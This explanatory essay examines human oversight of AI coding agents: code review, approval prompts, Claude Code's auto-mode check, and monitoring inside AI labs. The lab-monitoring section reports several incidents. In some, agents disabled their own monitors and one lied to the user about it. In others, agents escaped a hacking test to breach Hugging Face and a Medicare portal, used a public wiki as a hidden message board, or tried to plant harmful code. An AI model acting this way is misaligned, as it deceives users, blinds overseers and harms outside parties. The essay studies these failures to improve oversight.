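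True notes improved accuracy by only about two points, and the real benefit could have been zero. A company that passes a tool's assurances to an AI reviewer without checking them may therefore gain little and miss more flaws. If a human reviewer then approves the change because the AI reviewer found nothing, one false assurance has misled both reviewers.

### When there is more code than time to read it

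Suppose a senior engineer must sign off 40 AI-assisted changes a day but has time to read only 20 properly. One change in five is faulty, and a proper reading finds every fault. The engineer catches four faulty changes among the 20 they read, and the unread 20 contain another four. If the engineer faces equal blame for both kinds of mistake, they do best to approve all 20 unread changes, and four faults go live. If they are blamed mainly for faults they let through, with the override threshold of 0.1 from the earlier model, they hold all 20 back and delay 16 sound changes. More blame changes which mistake the engineer makes but doesn't give them time to read more changes.

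Naming a responsible reviewer is unlikely to improve checking much when there is more code than that person can read. It could help if the reviewer has spare time, or if it makes them choose more carefully which changes to read. Experienced people may be a better choice, since in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* about half of respondents with at least eight years' experience said they read every line, compared with roughly one in ten of those with less. But sending every change to senior engineers concentrates the work on fewer people. Requiring two reviewers takes even more reading time, and in Skitka's flight task a second crew member did not reduce errors.

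Making the submitter responsible, as the Linux kernel project does, is more promising. A developer who has to understand and defend each change before sending it can't honestly submit code faster than they can read it. The rule needs enforcement, because people can sign without reading. In Kupfer and colleagues' hiring experiment, telling people they were responsible did not make them check more. A company that counts merged pull requests also gives its developers a reason to sign quickly. A developer who has spent an hour directing an agent may share the mistaken assumptions behind its code, so important changes still need an independent reader.

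Automated tests can reduce that reader's work by running the code and comparing the result with the expected one. However, an agent that misunderstood the task may write code and tests that contain the same misunderstanding, so a test is stronger evidence if someone other than the agent decided the expected result. Rahman and colleagues' respondents said they would inspect or run tests more often for AI-written code, but only 24% named tests as their main reason for approving it, compared with 41% for human-written code.

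Provenance, the record of how code was written, is most useful when it is specific. At the company He and colleagues studied, about 90% of pull requests eventually carried the AI label, so it was little help in deciding where to look. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* points out that a single pull request can mix human code, generated code, generated tests and later human repairs, and recommends labelling smaller units where the team's tools can track them. A reviewer with ten minutes could then start with the generated parts that no person has edited.

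The argument for smaller changes is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly indirect. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, complexity led participants to accept more wrong revisions, so simpler changes should be easier to judge. At the company He and colleagues studied, however, the median pull request grew by about three quarters. Splitting a large change also doesn't reduce the total amount of code, and it can hide a fault in how the parts work together if different people review them.

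## Human approval of AI agents' actions

A coding agent can do damage before anyone reviews its code, because it runs commands on a real computer while it works. A command can delete files, install software or send data to an outside server. Many agents therefore wait for a person to approve a risky command before running it.

### What the prompt asks of the user

Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, asked for approval by default. It displayed the command, and the user could allow it, refuse it, or tell the program not to ask again about commands of that kind. This arrangement formally gives the user full authority. It also makes them answerable for the result, because they chose to allow the command, even if they only glanced at it and didn't understand it. Like the operator of the Tempe test car, the user has little to do for most of the session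 but may be blamed for a single lapse.

Users asked to approve a command often can't tell from the prompt what it will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. A few reports fall into both groups. For example, the command "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but it runs whatever instructions the file setup.py contains. A user who can't see those instructions can refuse the command but lacks the knowledge that Sterz and colleagues require of an effective overseer. All 290 reports describe damage, so they don't show how often a prompt prevented it.

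Some users turn off approval prompts because they would otherwise have to answer hundreds in a session. Users who leave them on may stop reading them because of approval fatigue, the decline in attention that comes with approving many requests, most of them harmless.

### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on whether people notice a dangerous request among harmless ones. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Approving it caused no harm.

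The testers blocked the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Auto mode, an automated check that Anthropic built to replace most prompts, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved and allowed 6 that they blocked.

| | Tester blocked it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| **Check blocked it** | 137 | 800 |
| **Check allowed it** | 6 | 110 |

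People added very little to the check. They caught about 5% of the dangerous commands it let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked. Requiring approval from both the check and a person would have raised the share of dangerous commands blocked from 89.0% to only 89.6%.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, although the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been less careful from the start. Fatigue can't explain most of the misses. If all the testers had kept blocking at the early rate of 17%, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143 and would still have approved 874.

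A more likely reason for the low starting rate is that the testers had almost nothing to lose. The code wasn't theirs, and nobody would ask them about a lost database. The earlier model predicts that people facing so small a penalty would click "approve" without checking. The testers may also have known too little about the project to recognise the danger.

The experiment did not vary blame, so it measures how people review commands when they have little at stake. It doesn't show whether developers who would have to answer for the damage would read more carefully. For this experiment, Anthropic also doesn't report how many harmless commands the testers or the check refused, so the results cover only failures to stop harmful commands.

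### Approvals on real projects

Developers using Claude Code on their own work have more to lose, and they approve 97% of permission prompts. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) had reported a rate of 93%. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9% of commands, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless.

When Claude Code presents a plan for approval, however, users reject it 39% of the time. Anthropic takes this as a sign that people examine plans more closely than commands. But users may reject a safe plan because they prefer another approach, whereas most commands give them nothing to object to. Still, the contrast suggests that users are willing to say no when they understand what they are being asked to approve and have an opinion about it.

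People can also oversee an agent at stages other than planning. Drawing on interviews with 17 experienced developers, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) identifies four kinds of oversight: setting limits beforehand, planning with the agent, watching it work, and reviewing the result.

Many commands run without a prompt for approval. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule allowing some commands to run automatically. Some of these rules allowed any command, and many others allowed any script in a given programming language, which is nearly as permissive in practice. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

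Anthropic also compared the harm done in real sessions with manual approval and in auto mode. It used sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A language model rated the severity of any harm and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

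These users had chosen their own mode, so the groups may have differed in skill or in the work they did. Developers who work on live databases might prefer to approve commands by hand, which would put more dangerous work in the manual group. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more trivial problems in auto mode, serious harm would make up a smaller share of its flagged sessions. Some manual sessions could also have had one of the broad rules that let commands run without the user seeing them. Auto mode sets those rules aside, so part of the gap may come from comparing an automated check with no review at all.

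### How the automated check works

The check starts from the assumption that anything the user didn't ask for is unauthorised. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handled each action in March 2026:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead, as do edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo later.
2. A language model gives almost everything else a quick yes or no, and leans towards blocking.
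3. If the quick answer is to block, the model considers the same material again and reasons through it before deciding.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence whether it approves a command. A separate filter checks the web pages and files the agent reads for hidden instructions.

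Anthropic measured both kinds of error using 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions and 52 real cases in which the agent had tried to do something dangerous that the user had not authorised. In one case from its incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (separate lines of work on the code), and it tried to delete branches on the shared server.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
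|---|---|---|
| Quick answer only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Quick answer and second look | 0.4% | 17% |

Suppose an agent takes 10,000 harmless actions and 10 overreaching ones. The full check blocks about 40 of the harmless actions and 8 of the overreaching ones, so five out of six blocks are wrongful overrides. Without the second look, the check would catch one more overreaching action but block 810 more harmless ones. Each needless block is a minor setback because the agent usually finds another route, but the agent would have to make hundreds of extra attempts for every additional overreaching action caught.

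In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. A request to clean up a pull request, for instance, is not permission to overwrite its history. The user's earlier approval of a similar action could also mislead the model. A hasty approval may therefore make the model less likely to catch a similar action later in the session.

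The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. So in at least some of them, a person working on a real project caught the danger. Anthropic does not say whether the check missed those actions, but the experiment with hired testers may underestimate how much an attentive owner can add.

Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested it with artificial attacks and found that it missed 12% of them before the changes and 7% after. These attacks were designed to defeat the check, so neither figure is directly comparable with the 17%.

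If the check blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. The user, who may have spent the past hour doing something else, then has to decide about a session in which something has probably gone wrong. They may pay more attention because prompts have become rare, or they may see the blocks as a nuisance and approve whatever gets the agent moving again. Neither the March tests nor the August experiment measured how well people decide in this situation.

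### Does a safer check become an authority?

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In October it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. A company that makes a check the default and calls it safer is in effect telling users that they can rely on the check. If the first half of the two-part claim is right, users should then make more omission errors, because they will assume that nothing is wrong when the check doesn't block an action.

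Anthropic warns that the check doesn't eliminate risk, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It is unclear whether many users will read that advice, which is similar to Tesla's instructions telling drivers to keep watching.

Over-trust would have to be severe to cancel out the benefit for a typical user. At the rates in the experiment, testers would let through 86 of 100 dangerous commands and the check would let through 11, so an agent would have to attempt nearly eight times as many under the check for the same number to get through. But a user who reads every command and catches 95 in 100 would let through only 5, so switching to auto mode would more than double the number that get through.

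Users of auto mode could also check the finished work less carefully, which Anthropic's comparison doesn't measure. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the risk is real. In its experiment, 36 people did programming tasks with an agent whose code was correct, contained a defect that automated tests did not reveal, or visibly failed. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects, while remaining highly confident. A harmful command that an automated check has let through is like a hidden defect because nothing prompts the user to look more closely. However, the experiment did not vary how much authority the tests had, so participants may simply have been saving effort.

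Showing people more of what the agent did may not solve this. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web-browsing agent that lists each of its steps. In an early test, people used it to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of the 12 attempts ended in a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Another 12 participants found errors faster with it, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve, and when they missed an error they were more confident that the agent was right. With so few participants, the study could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy.

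Some of an agent's most important choices would never trigger a permission check, because they involve no dangerous command. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 professional analysts to evaluate a policy with a coding agent. At four points in the analysis, the agent favoured one of two defensible options, selected by a coin flip. The analysts didn't know this. They went with the agent's choice 86% of the time, whereas 50% would have meant the agent had no influence.

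Both options were reasonable, so following the agent was not an error. The analysts' explanations are more troubling for accountability. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. More than half considered the final recommendation more their own than the agent's. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) notes that people usually assume experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. Process accountability depends on much the same assumption. A supervisor who asks for a justification may hear the agent's reasoning from someone who sincerely believes it is their own.

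### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Users can also oversee an agent by letting it run and stopping it when it goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people move towards this approach as they gain experience with Claude Code. New users let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Over the same range of experience, the share of turns (stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) in which users interrupted the agent rose from 5% to around 9%.

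Anthropic interprets fewer approvals as a change in oversight strategy, which doesn't necessarily mean less oversight. On this reading, people who approve each action in advance seldom need to interrupt the agent, while people who let it run have to monitor it.

Experienced users' higher interruption rate is weaker evidence of watchfulness than it seems. An agent that doesn't stop for approval can do more per turn, which gives the user more to interrupt. If an experienced user's turns contained three times as many actions as a new user's, interrupting 9% of turns would mean fewer interruptions per action than the new user's 5%. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* notes that even experienced users leave more than 90% of turns uninterrupted.

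Most of the common reasons for interrupting had little to do with preventing harm:

| Reason for interrupting | Share of interruptions |
|---|---|
| To supply missing technical information or a correction | 32% |
| The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| The user wanted to take the next step personally | 7% |
| The user changed the requirements | 5% |

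Claude itself sorted these interruptions into groups that don't distinguish necessary interruptions from needless ones. For example, stopping an agent that seems stuck is a wrongful override if the agent would have finished correctly a minute later. The study shows that experienced users intervene more often per turn, but it can't show whether they choose better moments to do so.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". Anthropic sells the agent and gains from fewer interruptions, but its argument is consistent with the low catch rate in its later experiment. The case for having people watch the agent instead is less certain, because the usage study did not measure how much harm users prevented.

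### Needless refusals in a simulated day

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that counted both the overreaching actions people allowed and the necessary ones that didn't go ahead. In the experiment, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of emails, travel and purchases. The assistant proposed 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its assigned tasks, and seven went beyond them, such as reading the user's private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

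One group of participants approved or refused each action themselves. A second group had help from a language model that let eight necessary actions through and referred the other ten, including all seven overreaching ones, to the participant. A third group set rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each.

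| | Approve every action | Model filters actions | Own standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Average time spent | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

People who reviewed every action let through an average of 2.8 overreaching actions and refused about 0.6 necessary ones. When the model filtered out eight harmless requests first, the averages were 3.2 and 0.3. These differences are small and may be due to chance. But filtering did not make people noticeably better at refusing overreaching actions, even though these made up seven of the ten remaining requests. This is discouraging for any system that sends only doubtful cases to a person. However, 18 prompts were hardly enough to cause approval fatigue, and filtering might help more in a long session.

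Standing rules performed worst of the three arrangements. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions themselves, and they approved two thirds of the overreaching actions they were asked about. They had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group. Yet participants felt highly in control under all three. After Yan corrected for multiple comparisons, the difference between standing rules and approving every action was still statistically significant, but the difference between standing rules and the model's filter no longer was.

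These participants blocked a far larger share of bad actions than Anthropic's testers did. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including any amount of money and who would receive it, and seven of the 18 actions were bad, compared with one among dozens in Anthropic's test. Either difference could have helped. The experiments also used different people and tasks, so the comparison can't show how much clearer prompts would improve the review of code.

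Some of the approvals that Yan counted as failures may not have been mistakes. Almost everyone approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, which the assistant hadn't been asked to make but many travellers would welcome. Approving other actions, such as posting publicly that the user was away from home, is harder to defend. Participants couldn't lose money or privacy in the simulation, so, like Anthropic's testers, they had little reason to fear either kind of mistake.

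## Monitoring of AI systems inside the laboratories

AI companies use their own agents to write code and do research, and they test new models before anyone outside can use them. The agents produce far more activity than people could read, so another AI model often reads it first. This monitor scores each agent's activity, staff review what it flags, and someone decides whether to stop the agent or tell people outside the company.

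Staff in this position oversee two automated systems, the agent and the monitor. If they dismiss a correct alert, they wrongly override the monitor and let the agent's error through. If they stop a harmless agent because of a false alert, they follow the monitor when it is wrong. If the monitor raises no alert while an agent misbehaves, they will probably miss the misbehavior, which is an omission error.

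### What OpenAI's monitor sees

OpenAI monitored tens of millions of its coding agents' sessions over five months, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. None triggered the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 triggered moderate alerts, which OpenAI's safety oversight and security incident teams reviewed. Many of these alerts came from staff testing the monitor. The company aimed to get the more serious cases to a person within 30 minutes.

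The monitor raised about seven moderate alerts a day, few enough for people to read properly. If it covered at least 20 million sessions, at most about one session in 20,000 produced a false moderate alert. But reviewers see only the alerts, and these figures don't show what share of them were false.

They also don't show how much the monitor missed. OpenAI said the monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, but employees can report only what they notice.

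In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that its monitors were not running on those tests. The company now requires them whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in tests or in reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward.

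An agent can also weaken the monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) describes two cases OpenAI disclosed in October. In one, an agent doing a repair turned off automatic alerts to the security team. It treated an earlier instruction not to send messages, given for a different step, as a reason to turn off the alerts. In the other, an agent removed a monitor while moving a program, then told the user it had not.

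Both agents considered whether to keep the safeguards, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. Anthropic's automated approval check made a similar mistake when it treated a request to tidy up as consent to something more destructive. OpenAI said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence, but that it had no satisfactory explanation. It had also seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring switched off, according to *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (The Korea Times, 2026).

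The people who gave those instructions had authority over the agents, but they had not knowingly agreed to weaken the monitoring. In the second case, the agent's false answer also made the change harder to discover. Blaming the user for such a change would do little to prevent the next one. The security team was in a worse position, because a disabled alert system looks the same as one that has detected nothing.

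### Warnings before the July breach

In the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI staff saw several signs of trouble. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes how they responded:

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July incident did not know about the message board |
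| 27 June | A security tool flagged suspicious activity on the research network | On-call staff traced it to a hacking test and advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Staff investigating an outage found that agents had taken control of a shared software service | They rebuilt the service, and hacking tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

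The breach took place between 11 and 13 July, so three of the four warnings came before it. At the end of June, the monitoring tool correctly raised an alert. People reviewed it but let the test continue, which in hindsight was a mistake.

It is less clear who had the authority to stop the test. OpenAI writes that the on-call staff "advised" against stopping, which leaves open whether someone else made the decision. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) uses the word "determined" instead. OpenAI has since promised to clarify who can pause or end a run, which suggests not all staff knew this in June.

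OpenAI blames weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated the early signs. It does not single out an employee or say whether anyone on call feared blame for stopping a test. The staff may simply have taken the alerts for a normal part of the test, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack things.

### How false alarms affect security analysts

Security analysts do similar work at many companies, reviewing alarms from software that looks for intruders on a network. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate on Analyst Performance*, Layman and Roden (2023) asked people to judge whether simulated alarms were real. Half of the alarms were false for one group, and 86% were false for the other.

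The group with more false alarms took 40% longer, and its precision (the share of alarms it judged real that were real) was 47% lower. But the groups did not differ significantly in how many of the real alarms they recognised.

The lower precision doesn't mean that people got worse at telling real alarms from false ones. Suppose an analyst recognises 80% of real alarms and wrongly confirms 20% of false ones. When half of 100 alarms are real, the analyst confirms 40 real and 10 false ones, a precision of 80%. When only 14 are real, the analyst confirms about 11 real and 17 false ones, and precision falls by about half, to 39%, with no change in skill or caution.

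False alarms therefore took up these participants' time, but there was no clear sign that they dismissed more real alarms as a result. But an experiment can't reproduce months of night shifts, and Anthropic's hired testers did become less likely to block a dangerous command later in a session. The alarm study also varied only the rate of false alarms, so it did not test the effect of blame.

### The visible cost of stopping a run

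Stopping a run visibly sets a laboratory back. After the July breach, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the models it was preparing for release and kept its largest planned run on hold, describing "significant cost and delays to frontier research". Dismissing a warning usually has no immediate effect on the laboratory, which may never hear about harm that happens on someone else's computers.

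The override threshold from the earlier model shows how this could affect decisions. The following example is an inference, and its numbers are invented because no laboratory has published the penalties its staff expect. Suppose a responder who stops a harmless run always has to explain the delay, which counts as a personal penalty of 5 units. A responder who dismisses a real warning faces a penalty of 50, but only one in 50 such mistakes is discovered, so the expected penalty is 1. The responder's threshold is 5 / (5 + 1), or about 0.83. They will let a run continue even if they think the agent is probably doing something dangerous, as long as they put the probability below 0.83.

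The company's interests could be very different from those of its staff. If a needless stop costs the company $1 million and a serious incident costs it $99 million, it should want staff to stop any run with more than a 1% chance of causing such an incident. This gap arises even if no one tells staff to take risks.

A company could narrow the gap by having someone recheck a random fifth of dismissed alerts. If the recheck always recognised a real warning, the expected penalty for dismissing it would rise from 1 to at least 10, and the threshold would fall to about 0.33. If staff also knew that nobody would hold a reasonable pause against them, and this cut the personal penalty for pausing from 5 to 0.5, the threshold would fall to about 0.05.

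Under a new OpenAI rule, security and research staff who are paged about the most severe alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This is a form of process accountability, since a responder who pauses a harmless run has followed the rule. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to continue. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers the page.

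Public support from laboratory leaders may also help. The newsletter thezvi quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, as saying, "I think it is a good time to slow down."

The rule still depends on what responders count as proof. Someone who badly wants a test to finish could accept a weak explanation in the 29th minute. The rule will also cause needless pauses, and OpenAI has not said how many it expects or has had. If severe alerts stay as rare as they were among the coding agents, the pauses will cause little disruption, but hacking tests may produce far more of these alerts.

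OpenAI says its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the investigation to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour, so an unfamiliar kind of incident would be a harder test. A page alone would not have been enough either, since the June alert also reached people in time.

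### The British test that reached a real project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. In July it ran a hacking test with access to the open internet and some safety filters switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of the research systems on 28 July. Staff investigated and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations.

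Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* reports 19 unsanctioned actions by two models, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, an agent tried to add harmful code to an open-source software project. AISI knew of no real-world harm.

A human-led security team caught this by watching the network for unusual traffic. That kind of check doesn't rely on what the agent reports about itself or on what testers expect it to do. But the team detected data that had already left, which was too late to prevent the first actions.

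The testers had relied partly on the models' own training. They had not told the agents to avoid social engineering (manipulating people to get access). AISI said it had not been obvious before the incident that models with alignment training needed to be told this. This kind of over-trust can occur without a rule that makes the system the authority. The testers kept full authority over the test but assumed that the models would respect unstated limits. The test was also misconfigured and had no apparent solution, which AISI thought had pushed the models towards more extreme methods, according to Cyber Daily.

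Several parties share responsibility for the incident. AISI designed the test and switched off filters, while Anthropic and OpenAI had trained the models. AISI also had to detect the problem, investigate its own part in it and tell the public. It published its findings, including its own mistakes.

### Deciding when to tell outsiders

In June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It was an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. Australia learned of the breach in September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates, in Australian time:

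- **19 June.** The agent enters the portal and retrieves public and non-public data.
- **12 August.** By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the breach, after a review of billions of past runs.
- **10 September.** The team emails an address that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public.
- **11 September.** Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
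- **15 September.** The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists.

Nobody at OpenAI seems to have been monitoring in June in a way that would have caught the breach. The company discovered it only because it reviewed old runs after the Hugging Face incident, and might otherwise have missed it. OpenAI said in its email that its review had found no evidence of access to patients' records or personal information.

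OpenAI knew what had happened for at least 29 of the 83 days between the breach and the email. It had wanted to finish investigating and then give the agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), but later said it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The agency could have begun checking its own server with much less than a full account, though waiting for certainty is a reasonable way to avoid a false alarm. The agency took five days to confirm the problem.

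Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese blamed OpenAI for taking too long. The Australian government also had delays, and the prime minister's office did not hear of the breach until nine days after the email. The published timeline identifies the teams that handled the warning, but not who at OpenAI was responsible for deciding when to tell Australia.

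A company deciding whether to report an incident has much the same incentives as a responder deciding whether to stop a run. Reporting it will certainly be embarrassing, and nobody may ever find out if the company stays silent. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI also stayed quiet for weeks about agents that had used a German wiki as a message board. After Reuters reported on the wiki, the company said the industry lacked clear standards for disclosing such behaviour, according to CTech's *OpenAI admits its AI agents used a wiki as a springboard*.

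The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. But The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that this duty applies once a model is on the market, and the model mainly responsible for that breach was never released. A laboratory may therefore have the least legal duty to report on the models it tests with the fewest safeguards.

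### Safety teams and outside auditors

On 3 December 2026 the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The deadlines implement voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September.

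The companies will therefore have to appoint their teams and auditors a month before they know the minimum standards. OpenAI already had teams that reviewed alerts when its staff let the test continue in June, so having a team does not ensure that staff will stop a test after a warning.

The deadlines apply to companies, and a company could meet both without deciding which employee may stop a run, who must tell an affected government, or what happens to someone who makes the wrong decision. The January standards could settle some of these questions. If they covered only missed warnings, staff might start stopping runs too often. Auditors who saw only the incidents a company had already recognised would miss any real warnings that staff had dismissed. Auditors could count both missed warnings and unnecessary stops by checking a random sample of closed alerts and paused runs.
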